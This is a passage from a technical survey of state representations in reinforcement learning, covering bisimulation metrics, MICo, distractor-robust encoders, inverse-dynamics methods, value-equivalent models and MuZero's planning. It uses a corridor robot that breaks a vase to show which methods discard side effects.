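Computing the metric is slow because every iteration requires finding an optimal transport plan for each pair of states and each action. In the 2006 experiments, the exact method took 41 seconds on a grid world with 36 states at a discount factor of 0.9 and failed to finish on one with 100 states. With each distribution estimated from ten samples, the larger problem took about ten minutes, and the resulting groups of states were almost as good.

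Those grid worlds were deterministic, so the exact method was solving transport problems that had only one plan. Castro built an algorithm on this observation. It starts with an estimate of zero for every pair of states. It then repeatedly takes two recorded transitions with the same action, adds the difference in reward to the discounted distance between the next states, and raises the pair's estimate to that sum if the sum is larger. The estimates converge to the exact metric if the algorithm keeps sampling every pair and action. However, it works only when each action has a single result, and the on-policy version also needs a deterministic policy.

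Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2021), in *MICo*, kept chance and gave up the cheapest plan. MICo stands for matching under independent couplings:

$$U^\pi(x,y) = |R^\pi(x) - R^\pi(y)| + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[U^\pi(x',y')\big],$$

where $x'$ and $y'$ are next states drawn independently of each other. In the transport example, this amounts to splitting each half-unit of earth evenly between the two destinations, at a cost of 0.95 instead of 0.45. It is also what an agent gets by experience. If it takes one sampled next state for each robot, looks up the distance between them and averages over many such pairs, it arrives at 0.95 and never at 0.45. An agent can therefore learn MICo from samples with the same kind of update as it uses for values. The exact calculation is cheaper too, by a factor of the number of states and another of the number of actions. MICo also keeps the bound on the difference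 in $V^\pi$.

It loses the guarantee that a state is at distance zero from itself. Suppose the robot tosses a coin at every step. Two copies of the robot at Start go to different places half the time, one to the Hall and the other to the Lobby, which are 1.9 apart. So the distance from Start to itself is $0.9 \times 0.5 \times 1.9 = 0.855$, the same as the distance from Start to the Lobby. Castro and colleagues call such a measure a "diffuse metric". The self-distance reflects how much chance there is in a state's future. The vase doesn't affect it, since Start with an intact vase is just as far from itself as from Start with a broken one.

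An ordinary distance from a latent state to itself is zero, so a network that uses one can't reproduce a positive self-distance. The paper therefore also defines a reduced MICo, which subtracts half of each state's self-distance. The reduced distance from a state to itself is zero, but the reduced distance between two states is no longer an upper bound on their difference in value. In one example, a state gives a reward of 1 per step and leads with equal probability back to itself or to a dead end. The two states differ in value by 1.8, but the reduced distance between them is only 1.29. On randomly generated problems, with 100 random policies each, the reduced distance still exceeded the difference in value on average, and by a smaller margin than either the full MICo or the on-policy metric.

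| Distance | Start to Lobby | Start to itself | Value difference it bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisimulation metric | 1.71 | 0 | Under the best policy (here 0) |
| On-policy, coin-tossing robot | 0.855 | 0 | Under that policy (here 0.045) |
| MICo, coin-tossing robot | 0.855 | 0.855 | Under that policy (here 0.045) |
| Reduced MICo, coin-tossing robot | 0.43 | 0 | None guaranteed |

Another repair, SimSR (2022), uses the cosine distance between latent states. *PAMD* (2026) points out that this makes every self-distance zero. SimSR leaves MICo's target unchanged, so the network can't match it wherever the target self-distance is positive. The problem remains in the revision by Zhang and colleagues, which draws the two actions independently. The state with rewards of 0 and 1 therefore differs from itself by one half on average, as much as it differs from the other state.

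Deep networks usually learn an approximation of one of these distances. According to *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025), some methods replace the transport problem with a distance between Gaussian distributions, which has a simple formula.

### When every distance shrinks to zero

A difference in reward, now or later, is the only thing that can separate two states under any of these definitions. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, examined what follows when rewards are rare or nearly constant. For on-policy bisimulation,

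$$\max_{x,y} d^\pi(x,y) \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \max_{x,y} |R^\pi(x) - R^\pi(y)|.$$

If the policy collects the same reward in every state, whether 0 or 1, the right-hand side is zero and so is every distance. An encoder that reproduces these distances exactly maps every observation to the same point.

We can see this in the corridor by giving the robot a third action, waiting, which earns nothing and leaves the state unchanged. The distances in the first table stay the same, but for a robot that always waits, the on-policy distance between any two of the ten states is zero, even between Start and Goal. This is correct for that policy, since every state has value zero under it. But the robot uses the same latent state to look for a better policy. If it has seen no reward, it has no distinctions to guide that search, and it may merge states that differ only in rewards it hasn't reached yet.

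The original metric doesn't collapse here because it also accounts for actions the robot never takes. But an agent that learns the metric from samples has nearly the same problem, because in Castro's algorithm every estimate starts at zero and rises only after a recorded transition introduces a difference in reward.

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong also found the opposite failure, in which the latent vectors grow without limit, and prevented it by capping their length. To counter collapse, they added a reward for transitions that the agent's model predicts badly, and trained the encoder so that the action taken between two consecutive states could be predicted from their latent vectors. Both methods give the encoder a training signal besides the task's reward.

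In *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) still used reward, but replaced the observed reward with a random draw from a learned prediction. Because the prediction always has some spread, two draws almost always differ, and they proved that the distances then stay above zero on average even where every reward is zero. This keeps the encoder training, but spread alone can't show which states differ, since two draws for the same state would also differ. The useful part is probably the predictor's training target, a sum of rewards over several steps, which passes information about a reward back to earlier states.

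A collapse caused by rare rewards ends when the agent finds the reward, but the distance between the states with the vase intact and broken stays at zero, because no amount of experience with this reward function will produce a difference. A designer who used the metric to measure how much the robot had changed the world would get 1.9 for its step from the Lobby to the Ramp and 0 for breaking the vase.

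## Learning to ignore distractors, and how a distractor differs from a side effect

Researchers who train encoders on bisimulation distances mostly want agents that keep working when the background changes. A common test replaces the plain background behind a simulated robot, such as a running cheetah, with a natural video. The video is irrelevant to the task, but a world model trained to reconstruct each image has to represent it. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Task Informed Abstractions*, trained the same model at half, normal and double size on the cheetah task. With a plain background, size hardly mattered, so even the smallest model could represent everything the task needed. With a complex background, irrelevant features took up most of the model's capacity.

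### Deep Bisimulation for Control

An early answer was to train the encoder so that distances between latent states equal bisimulation distances. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, had self-driving cars in mind, whose cameras mostly show things like clouds and buildings that don't affect the driving. Their method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), repeats five steps:

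1. The agent encodes the current image, acts, and stores the image, the action, the reward and the next image.
2. It draws a batch of stored steps and pairs each with another step by shuffling a copy of the batch.
3. For each pair, it computes a target distance: the difference in reward plus the discounted distance between the predicted next latent states.
4. It adjusts the encoder so that the distance between the two current latent states moves towards the target.
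5. It trains the model that predicts the next latent state, and it improves the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard model-free algorithm. SAC's value loss also adjusts the encoder.

The loss in the fourth step is

$$J(\phi) = \Big( \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert_1 - |r_i - r_j| - \gamma\, W_2\big(\hat P(\cdot \mid \bar z_i, a_i),\, \hat P(\cdot \mid \bar z_j, a_j)\big) \Big)^2.$$

The bars over $z_i$ and $z_j$ mean that training treats these copies as constants, so the encoder can't reduce the loss by moving the target. The transition model $\hat P$ outputs Gaussian distributions with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, which turns the transport problem into simple arithmetic:

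$$W_2^2 = \lVert \mu_i - \mu_j \rVert_2^2 + \lVert \Sigma_i^{1/2} - \Sigma_j^{1/2} \rVert_F^2.$$

This removes distractors such as a television in the corridor that the camera can see. When two images of the robot at Goal differ only in what is on the screen, both rewards are 0 and the robot stays where it is. The target for the distance between their latent states is therefore 0.9 times the distance between the next two latent states, which also represent Goal with different pictures on the screen. Each round of training shrinks the distance by about 10 per cent, until it vanishes. Images of the other places that differ only in the screen also converge, because those places lead to Goal. Lobby and Ramp stay apart because a reward separates them. The same arithmetic applies to two images that differ only in whether the vase is broken, so training removes that difference too.

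In the original experiments, DBC handled video backgrounds much better than methods that reconstruct the image. On a simulated highway, it learned a latent state that ignored clouds, weather and the time of day. DBC has performed less well in later comparisons.

### How much the metric contributes

DBC trains its encoder on several losses at once, so a good score doesn't show that the bisimulation distance caused it. Luo, Ni and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these losses in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, which compares five metric-learning methods with two baselines that have no metric loss. The five methods were DBC; DBC-normed, which caps the length of the latent vectors as Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong proposed; MICo; SimSR; and RAP, which estimates the reward difference differently. The baselines were plain SAC and DeepMDP, which adds one loss to SAC for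 predicting the reward and another for predicting the next latent state (self-prediction).

The tests came from a standard suite of simulated robots. In 20 tasks the agent received the robot's joint positions and similar numbers, with random noise appended, and in 14 it received images. Different kinds and strengths of noise brought the total to 370 configurations:

- 200 combinations of the 20 number-based tasks with ten levels of random noise
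- 84 combinations of the 14 image tasks with six backgrounds, from the clean original to colour video
- 30 in which a random matrix mixed the noise with the useful numbers
- 56 in which the test backgrounds differed from those in training

All of them fit a formal model called the exogenous block MDP, which Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*. Its latent state has two parts, an endogenous state $s$ and an exogenous state $\xi$, with separate dynamics:

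$$P(s', \xi' \mid s, \xi, a) = P(s' \mid s, a)\, P(\xi' \mid \xi).$$

Each observation contains enough information to recover both the endogenous and the exogenous parts of the state. In Efroni and colleagues' example, an agent walks beside a pond in a park. The agent's position is endogenous, and the ducks, the swaying trees and the changing light are exogenous.

Luo and colleagues used this split to measure how well an encoder filters noise. They took an observation and compared its latent state with two others. One came from an observation with the same $s$ but different noise, and the average distance to it is Pos. The other came from an observation drawn at random, and the average distance to it is Neg. The denoising factor is

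$$\mathrm{DF} = \frac{\mathrm{Neg} - \mathrm{Pos}}{\mathrm{Neg} + \mathrm{Pos}}.$$

If changing the television channel moves the latent state by 0.2 on average and a random change of scene moves it by 1.8, the factor is 0.8. A perfect filter has a factor of 1.

SimSR did best on most of the tasks with numerical inputs, and RAP did best on most of the image tasks. DBC consistently came last, while SAC and DeepMDP, which earlier papers had often left out of their comparisons, did fairly well. The greyscale video backgrounds that much of the field had used as its test were hardly more difficult for SAC and DeepMDP than a clean background.

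Much of SimSR's advantage came from parts other than its metric. It includes a self-prediction loss and rescales its latent vectors to unit length. Luo and colleagues gave the other methods a comparable ingredient, layer normalisation, which gives the entries of each latent vector a standard mean and spread. Averaged over the six number-based tasks that they chose for closer study, the returns (out of 1,000) were:

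| Method | Metric loss | Return without layer normalisation | Return with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | No | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | No | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | Yes | 226 | 312 |
| DBC-normed | Yes | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | Yes | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | Yes | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | Yes | 776 | 772 |

With normalisation, DeepMDP matches SimSR even though it uses no metric loss. The study then trained a second encoder alongside a SAC agent. Only one chosen loss shaped this encoder, so the agent's behaviour stayed comparable across losses. The metric losses filtered out some noise, but self-prediction alone filtered out more, and adding a metric loss to it generally brought no improvement.

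Theory suggests some reasons why these methods filter distractors imperfectly. The exact bisimulation metric would filter perfectly, but all five methods approximate the on-policy distance or MICo, which don't guarantee this for every policy. The methods also learn from an imperfect transition model and from stored rewards that earlier policies collected. However, the experiments with the second encoder used random noise, which no model can predict. This favours self-prediction, because an encoder gains nothing from keeping an unpredictable feature. Video distractors may not favour it as much, because the next frame of a video is partly predictable.

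### Two designs from 2026

Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, dropped distances altogether. Their method, VIBES, replaces the part of Dreamer (a widely used family of world models that redraw the image) that trains the model. It maximises the sum over time of

$$\log \frac{\hat p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})}{\hat p_{\text{adv}}(z_t \mid \text{history})} + \log \hat p(r_t \mid z_t, a_t).$$

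The second term trains the latent state to predict the reward. The fraction compares two predictions of the next latent state, one from the current latent state and one from an "adversary" network that has access to all past images and actions. If the adversary predicts better, the encoder has dropped information that helps predict the next latent state, and training pushes the encoder to restore it. Suppose again that a caretaker closes the Ramp after a breakage, and that the encoder records only the robot's place. The adversary can use the shards to predict that the robot will be stuck on the Ramp, so its predictions are better and the encoder learns to record the vase again. In the ordinary corridor, the shards don't help to predict the robot's place, so training doesn't push the encoder to keep them.

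Freed and colleagues proved that the best solutions are bisimulations whenever the latent state can be fully sufficient. Like the conditions on state abstraction, the objective allows the encoder to discard information but doesn't require it to. A bottleneck pushes it to do so, because each latent vector has length 1 and carries a fixed amount of random noise, which limits how much information it can hold.

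VIBES had a mean return of 701 on six tasks from the Distracting Control Suite, which plays videos behind the robot, changes its colour and moves the camera. The best earlier method scored 599, DreamerV3 277 and DBC 68. Without the adversary, VIBES still scored 606, more than any of the earlier methods. That version is essentially reward prediction and self-prediction on a normalised latent state, the combination that did so well for Luo and colleagues. Replacing the adversarial term with image reconstruction lowered the score to 417.

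A second benchmark placed a robot arm in front of photographs of real rooms. VIBES scored 562 on lifting a cube and 757 on turning a tap, compared with 607 and 851 for DreamerV3. The differences were not statistically significant, and VIBES used less than a third of the parameters. The researchers also found the five nearest latent states for each image. For DreamerV3, about 41 per cent of these neighbours came from images with the same room in the background. For VIBES, it was 8 per cent on the cube task and 6 per cent on the tap task. If an encoder ignored the room, the share would be about 1 per cent.

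*TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) keeps reconstruction but limits what the model has to redraw. The agent divides the image into an 8-by-8 grid and uses its previous latent state to decide how much of each cell to let through. The encoder receives only the masked image, and the decoder redraws only that. A penalty on the mask's total area pushes it to shrink. To stop the mask from blanking out everything, an inverse dynamics loss trains the network to predict the agent's last action from the change between two masked images.

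Over six tasks with a random background at every step, TaskSense averaged 490 and DreamerV3 averaged 397. On the clean versions, TaskSense averaged 708 and DreamerV3 averaged 777. The paper describes this as matching DreamerV3, although on one task (Walker Run) TaskSense scored 474 and DreamerV3 scored 724. In the cheetah task, the mask covered the animal's legs and left out the background, but it also left out the torso. Without the inverse-dynamics loss, the mask spread over the image.

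Islam and Huber acknowledge a weakness in their own design, which assumes that whatever reveals the agent's actions is what matters for the task. VIBES uses reward to decide what to keep, while TaskSense relies mostly on control. Both approaches would ignore a television playing in the background.

### The television, the weather and the vase

In an exogenous block MDP, the next exogenous state depends only on the current one, $P(\xi' \mid \xi)$, and not on the action. A television fits this definition because the robot doesn't affect its next picture, but whether the vase is broken at the next step depends on where the robot goes, so the vase can't be part of $\xi$. It can't be camera noise either, because once broken it stays broken. The vase therefore belongs to the endogenous state. The corridor has ten endogenous states, which the coarsest bisimulation groups into four blocks.

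Papers in this area can easily overlook the difference between what an agent can affect and what matters to its task. Efroni and colleagues describe the endogenous state as the information the agent can manipulate, while Luo and colleagues describe it as the task-relevant state. These descriptions agree as long as the agent can't change anything irrelevant to its task, which is true when every distractor is a random number or a background video.

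*Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) separated the two questions. Its example is a person who opens a curtain to let in sunlight and scares away a bird. The curtain and the bird both respond to the person's action, but only the curtain affects the light. The weather and a passing plane don't respond, and of those two only the weather affects the light. The corridor's contents fit the same four categories if we add a customer who pays a small bonus on sunny days.

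| | Affects reward | Does not affect reward |
|---|---|---|
| Agent can influence it | Curtain; the robot's place | Bird; the vase |
| Agent cannot influence it | Weather, in both examples | Plane; the television |

In the table, a distractor belongs in the bottom right cell and a side effect in the top right. Wang and colleagues treat everything outside the top left cell as "noise distractors", including the startled bird, because they argue that the best plan stays the same without them. They split the state into three variables: $x$ holds what planning needs, $y$ evolves on its own and may contribute to the reward, and $z$ may depend on everything, including the agent's actions, but influences nothing except itself. The vase is an example of $z$.

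The robot can ignore the sunny-day bonus because it is the same whatever the robot does. If rain closed the Ramp, the weather would affect the robot's movements and would have to be part of $x$. An uncontrollable fact also has to be part of $x$ if the reward depends on it in combination with the agent's state, as when a robot arm has to reach a randomly placed target. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models*, object that Denoised MDPs tend to overlook uncontrollable factors even where these influence reward. In Freed and colleagues' tests on the target-reaching task, VIBES scored 930 and no earlier method passed 598. They suspect a similar cause, since many methods favour whatever the agent moves and the target does not move.

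Wang and colleagues also sorted existing methods by the cells they keep. World models that reconstruct the image keep all four, and bisimulation keeps the left column. Their own method has two variants. The full one keeps only the top left cell. The simpler one omits $z$, so $x$ must represent any change the agent causes, and the model keeps the whole top row. They used the simpler variant in their experiments because the full one took longer to train and sometimes performed worse. The published agents should therefore keep a representation of the vase, although the theory behind them counts it as noise. With video backgrounds, the simpler variant averaged a return of 598 over three tasks, compared with 228 for an earlier version of Dreamer.

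In another test, a robot had to press a button that turns a television green. The model kept the arm, the button and the greenness of the screen, and treated the programme as noise. Parts of one object can belong in different cells, and changing the task can change which cell a part belongs in.

### Encoders that keep what the agent can change

Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, measured all four cells directly. Each image was a 12-by-12 grid with a moving pattern and a small patch in one corner that was either bright or dark. The versions differed in whether the agent's action switched the patch or it changed at random, and in whether the reward depended on it. Pendharkar trained identical encoders on different training signals, then used a linear probe to predict from the latent state whether the patch was bright or dark, with chance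 accuracy at 0.5.

| Training signal | Influenced, rewarded | Influenced, unrewarded | Not influenced, rewarded | Not influenced, unrewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redrawing the image | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Predicting the next latent state | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| The same, with reward | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| The same, with a controllability loss | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
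| Inverse dynamics | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |

The vase corresponds to the second column of figures. There, the encoder trained with reward lost the patch completely despite having spare capacity, while the encoder trained on inverse dynamics kept it. The controllability loss's score of 0.67 is an average over three runs, one of which scored 1.00 while the other two stayed near chance.

The scores in the inverse-dynamics row depend partly on how the agent acted. It mostly took the rewarded action, so its actions revealed the patch in the rewarded cells. With random actions, accuracy on the uncontrollable rewarded patch dropped to 0.52. The agent's original policy probably doesn't explain the score in the vase's column, because the uncontrollable unrewarded patch stayed at chance under that policy. The study used toy images and did not test large models.

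An encoder trained with inverse dynamics may discard things the agent can change, because it needs only enough information to identify the last action. TaskSense's mask could leave out the cheetah's torso because the legs were enough to identify the action. In the corridor, the move from Start to the Hall or the Lobby already reveals whether the robot turned left or right. Everywhere else the two actions have the same result, so no encoder could tell them apart. The encoder therefore needs to record only the robot's place, and can leave out the vase here too. Efroni and colleagues call this failure "over-abstraction".

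Their remedy, Predictive Path Elimination, works with whole sequences of actions. It runs many sequences and trains a classifier to identify each one from its final image. If the classifier can't distinguish two sequences, the algorithm treats them as leading to the same endogenous state and drops one. In the corridor, every sequence of three actions from Start ends at Goal. The vase starts intact, so shards in the final image mean that the sequence began with left. The vase alone lets the classifier tell these sequences from the others, so the algorithm keeps two versions of Goal where bisimulation keeps one. The television's picture doesn't depend on the actions, so it doesn't help the classifier.

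The algorithm learns these states without using a reward. It searches for a set of action sequences that reaches every endogenous state, so that the agent can plan for any reward specified later, such as a penalty for a broken vase.

Because of this generality, the number of samples the guarantee requires grows with the square of the number of endogenous states. Each breakable object can double the number of states, so ten more vases could multiply the states by 1,024 and the samples by about a million, while a bisimulation would still have four blocks.

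Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022) proposed a related method, AC-State, in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*. It predicts an action from the image before it and an image several steps later. In a robot arm experiment, AC-State recovered all of the arm's positions, while an encoder trained to reconstruct the image failed to recover them and a one-step inverse model merged three positions that were far apart.

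What the representation keeps depends on how far ahead the second image is. Two steps after Start, the robot is at Goal if it turned left and on the Ramp if it turned right. The action can still be inferred from the robot's position, so a horizon of two would lose the vase. After three steps the robot is at Goal either way, and the action can be inferred only from the vase, so a horizon of three would keep it. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (Rudolph, Chuck and colleagues, 2024) criticises multi-step methods for depending on a chosen horizon. It proposes action-bisimulation, which has the recursive form of a bisimulation metric but uses information about actions instead of reward.

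Another approach is based on empowerment, a measure of how much an agent can influence its surroundings. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) recommends empowerment-based encoders over bisimulation encoders when the task is unknown or may change. *CF-JEPA* (2026) also uses no reward data. It splits the latent state into a part that responds to actions and a part that changes independently of them, and it plans with only the first part. But an encoder that keeps only what the agent can influence may discard a traffic light, which matters for reward even though the agent cannot control it.

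A designer could combine the two signals and keep every cell except the television's. The inverse-dynamics loss that Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong added to prevent collapse does something like this, although Luo and colleagues left it out of their tests to isolate the metric. Jha, Lukas and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDreamer*, built the four cells into a large video model. They divided its latent state into four groups, fed the agent's action to two of them, and trained a reward predictor on two. The four groups together must reproduce the original latent state, so training gives the model no incentive to discard the vase. Planning improved modestly, from 0.175 to 0.199 on familiar tasks, where 0 is a random policy and 1 an expert. But every group is computed from the whole image, so the design doesn't guarantee that a broken vase will be represented in the group for things that the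 agent influences and the reward ignores. A penalty computed only from that group might miss it.

The guarantees for multi-step methods also depend on conditions that damage tends to violate. According to *Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026), the proof for AC-State assumes, among other things, that the endogenous state space has a bounded diameter, meaning that the agent can get from any endogenous state to any other within a fixed number of steps. A broken vase that nobody mends violates this condition because no sequence of actions makes it intact again. The proof covers scratches that the robot can polish away, but it covers irreversible damage only if somebody resets the room between runs.

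All of these encoders also learn what the agent can influence from what it did influence in the training data. If the robot always turned right during training, the vase would stand untouched in every image, and representing the vase would help an inverse model no more than representing the television.

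## Value-equivalent models and MuZero

An agent that plans needs both an encoder and a model that predicts where its actions lead. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) asked how much of the world such a model has to get right. They proposed judging a model only by the calculations the agent will use it for. If two models give the same results in those calculations, the agent can use either.

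A model here is a pair $\tilde m = (\tilde R, \tilde P)$ of a reward function and transition probabilities, and the tilde distinguishes it from the real environment. The calculations are Bellman updates for a policy $\pi$:

$$\mathcal T_\pi v(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \Big].$$

The update takes any function $v$ that gives each state a number and returns another such function. Repeating it leads to the value $V^\pi$ from any starting point. Unlike the update for the best policy, it averages over the policy's actions instead of taking the maximum. Value equivalence is relative to a chosen set $\Pi$ of policies and a chosen set $\mathcal V$ of functions. Two models are equivalent in this sense if their updates agree for every pairing of the two:

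$$\mathcal T_\pi v = \tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi v \qquad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and } v \in \mathcal V,$$

where $\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi$ is the same update computed with $\tilde R$ and $\tilde P$.

A value-equivalent model can be badly wrong about the world. Suppose that $\mathcal V$ contains only $V^*$, the best value in the corridor, and that $\Pi$ contains the policies "always left" and "always right". Turning left at Start leads to the Hall, but a model that predicts the Ramp gives the same update, because both states have a value of 1. Turning right leads to the Lobby, which has a value of 0.9, but a model can instead predict the Ramp with probability 0.9 and Goal with probability 0.1. $V^*$ also satisfies Bellman's equation in this model, so a planner that uses the model still finds the correct values and turns left. The robot would then walk into the Hall and break the vase,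 although its model predicted that it would reach the Ramp.

### How the choice of functions decides whether the vase counts

Nobody knows $V^*$ before training, so a designer has to require equivalence for more than one function. Grimm and colleagues proved that adding policies to $\Pi$ or functions to $\mathcal V$ can shrink the class of equivalent models but never enlarge it. The true model belongs to every such class if the agent can represent it. If $\Pi$ contains all policies and $\mathcal V$ contains all functions, only the true model is left.

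A small set of policies and functions is enough to get that far. Any policy in the corridor turns left with some probability and right otherwise, so its update in each state is a weighted average of the updates for "always left" and "always right". A model that gives correct updates for those two policies therefore gives correct updates for all policies. Similarly, if the model's rewards are correct and it gives correct updates for two functions, it also does so for any weighted sum of them. Every function on ten states is a weighted sum of any ten functions that are linearly independent, meaning that none of the ten is a weighted sum of the others.

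Grimm and colleagues also put a limit on how much freedom remains. If the rewards are known, the dimension of the class, meaning the number of quantities one can still choose independently, is at most

$$|\mathcal S|\,\big(|\mathcal S||\mathcal A| - mk\big).$$

Here $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states, $|\mathcal A|$ the number of actions, $k$ the number of linearly independent functions and $m$ the number of policies. The policies must also be independent, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the others, even if the weights can change from state to state. "Always left" and "always right" are independent in this sense, so $m = 2$. We multiply $m$ by $k$ because each new function adds one test of the model for every independent policy.

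The corridor has ten states and two actions, which gives 20 state-action pairs. For each pair, a model needs ten probabilities that add up to 1, so nine are free and an unconstrained model has 180 free numbers. If only functions of place matter, five basis functions are enough, one for each place, equal to 1 there and 0 elsewhere. The bound is then $10 \times (20 - 10) = 100$.

The model actually has only 20 degrees of freedom. To give correct updates for those five functions, it has to predict the robot's next place with certainty, but it can assign any probability to "the vase is broken next" for each of the 20 pairs. The bound is higher because its proof ignores the rule that probabilities can't be negative. Without that rule, a model could assign 0.3 to the Lobby with an intact vase and −0.3 to the Lobby with a broken vase, and the two would cancel in the expected value of any function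 of place.

Adding a single function, which is 1 if the vase is intact and 0 if it is broken, removes all 20 freedoms. The model already predicts the place correctly, and now it must also predict the state of the vase correctly.

| Functions that the model must handle | $k$ | Bound on the dimension | Actual dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| $V^*$ alone | 1 | 180 | 46 |
| All functions of place | 5 | 100 | 20 |
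| The same and "vase intact" | 6 | 80 | 0 |
| All functions | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Planning in the corridor never requires the extra function. Value iteration starts from zero, and each sweep produces another function that depends only on place, so a model can predict anything about the vase and still give the planner the same answer as the true model. Grimm and colleagues proved this in general for any set of functions closed under Bellman updates. A designer can make the model represent the vase by adding one function to the training target, without changing the reward. But the designer has to think of the vase first, the same difficulty Amodei and colleagues raised about penalties.

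In the 2020 paper's experiments, models trained for value equivalence, which can leave out details of the environment, led to better policies than models trained to maximize the likelihood of recorded transitions. The gap was widest when the models' capacity was most limited. The researchers recorded an agent acting at random in a four-room grid world, a game of catching a falling object, or a task of balancing a pole on a cart. They fitted the models to this data, planned with them and tested the resulting policies in the real environment.

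### Proper value equivalence

A model can also be wrong about every single step but right over longer stretches. For example, a machine might alternate between states A and B, giving a reward of 1 on leaving A and 0 on leaving B. A false model of it might stay in whichever state it starts in, giving a reward of about 0.526 per step in A and 0.474 in B. With a discount factor of 0.9, the machine and the model both return 1 over two steps from A and 0.9 over two steps from B, and both end in the state where they began. Their two-step updates therefore agree for any value function, although their one-step updates generally differ.

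Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, built a whole family of conditions from constructions like this. Order-$k$ equivalence requires $k$ updates in a row to give the same result:

$$\mathcal T_\pi^k v = \tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi^k v \qquad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and } v \in \mathcal V.$$

As $k$ grows, the starting function matters less and less, because repeated updates converge to the policy's value. In the limit, the condition no longer mentions functions at all. A model is proper value equivalent if it assigns every policy in $\Pi$ its true value:

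$$\tilde V^\pi = V^\pi \qquad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi.$$

Unlike the one-step condition, this one usually leaves many models even when $\Pi$ contains every policy. Any of them is good enough for planning, because a policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment. This guarantee holds as long as $\Pi$ contains every deterministic policy, meaning one that always takes the same action in the same state. Leaving out any of these can break the guarantee, because it might be the only optimal policy. In the four-room grid world, Grimm and colleagues picked one such model at random and followed the optimal policy in it. The model allowed many diagonal moves that the real grid forbids, but these errors cancelled out in the values.

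The 2021 paper also proves a theorem about irrelevant features. If the state consists of two parts, $x$ and $y$, and the values of all policies in $\Pi$ depend only on $x$, then a model can assign arbitrary behaviour to $y$ and remain proper value equivalent. The proof uses models in which $y$ always jumps to one fixed setting. In the corridor, such a model could make the vase intact on the next step whatever the robot does, even if the vase is already broken.

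The theorem covers only policies whose values do not depend on the feature, so it does not apply to a policy that reacts to the vase. This limit does not show up in the ordinary corridor, because the robot's choice matters only at Start and the robot never returns there. Suppose instead that the robot goes back to Start after each delivery to collect another parcel, so both actions at Goal lead to Start. Now take a policy that turns right while the vase is intact and left once it is broken. Its value at Start is 2.36 with an intact vase and 3.32 with a broken one, because the short route brings more frequent rewards. A model that correctly predicts where the robot goes but also predicts that the vase will break or mend by itself would get these values wrong.

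So equivalence for all policies can require a model to track the vase even though the reward doesn't depend on it. Equivalence for only the best policy doesn't require this, because that policy turns left and has a value of 3.32 in both conditions. The same distinction exists in state abstraction. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) describes proper value-equivalent models as abstractions that preserve the action values of every policy in $\Pi$. This is $Q^\pi$-irrelevance when $\Pi$ contains all policies, and close to $Q^*$-irrelevance when it contains only the best one. What a trained agent has to model therefore depends on which policies its training covers.

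### How MuZero plans

MuZero is the best-known agent of this kind. Its predecessor AlphaZero, also from DeepMind, played Go, chess and shogi by searching ahead with a simulator that contained the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the simulator with a learned model made of three networks:

- The representation network $h$ is the encoder. It turns the observations so far into a latent state $z^0$. For Atari video games, its input is the last 32 frames and the actions that led to them.
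- The dynamics network $g$ takes a latent state and a possible action, and outputs a predicted reward and the next latent state: $(\hat r^k, z^k) = g(z^{k-1}, a^k)$.
- The prediction network $f$ takes a latent state and outputs a policy and a value: $(\hat p^k, \hat v^k) = f(z^k)$.

Before each move, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures through repeated simulations. The root is $z^0$ and every other node is a latent state computed by $g$. For each action at each node, the program stores the visit count $N$, the average estimated return $Q$ and the policy prior $P$, which is the probability the prediction network gave to that action. Each simulation adds one node to the tree and has three stages.

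1. **Selection.** Starting from the root, the program repeatedly picks the action with the highest score until it reaches an action it hasn't tried. The score is
$$Q(z,a) + c\, P(z,a)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1 + N(z,a)}.$$
The first term favours actions that have done well. The second favours actions that the prior rates highly and that have had few visits. In searches of MuZero's size, $c$ stays close to 1.25, and the program rescales $Q$ to lie between 0 and 1.
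2. **Expansion.** The dynamics network computes the reward and latent state for the new action, and the prediction network computes a policy and a value for that latent state.
3. **Backup.** The program adds the predicted rewards along the path to the discounted value at its end, and updates $Q$ and $N$ for each action on the way.

After 800 simulations in board games or 50 in Atari, MuZero converts the visit counts at the root into a probability for each action, called the search policy, and samples its move from these probabilities. In the corridor, with accurate networks, the estimates at Start are again 0.9 for left and 0.81 for right, so most visits go to left.

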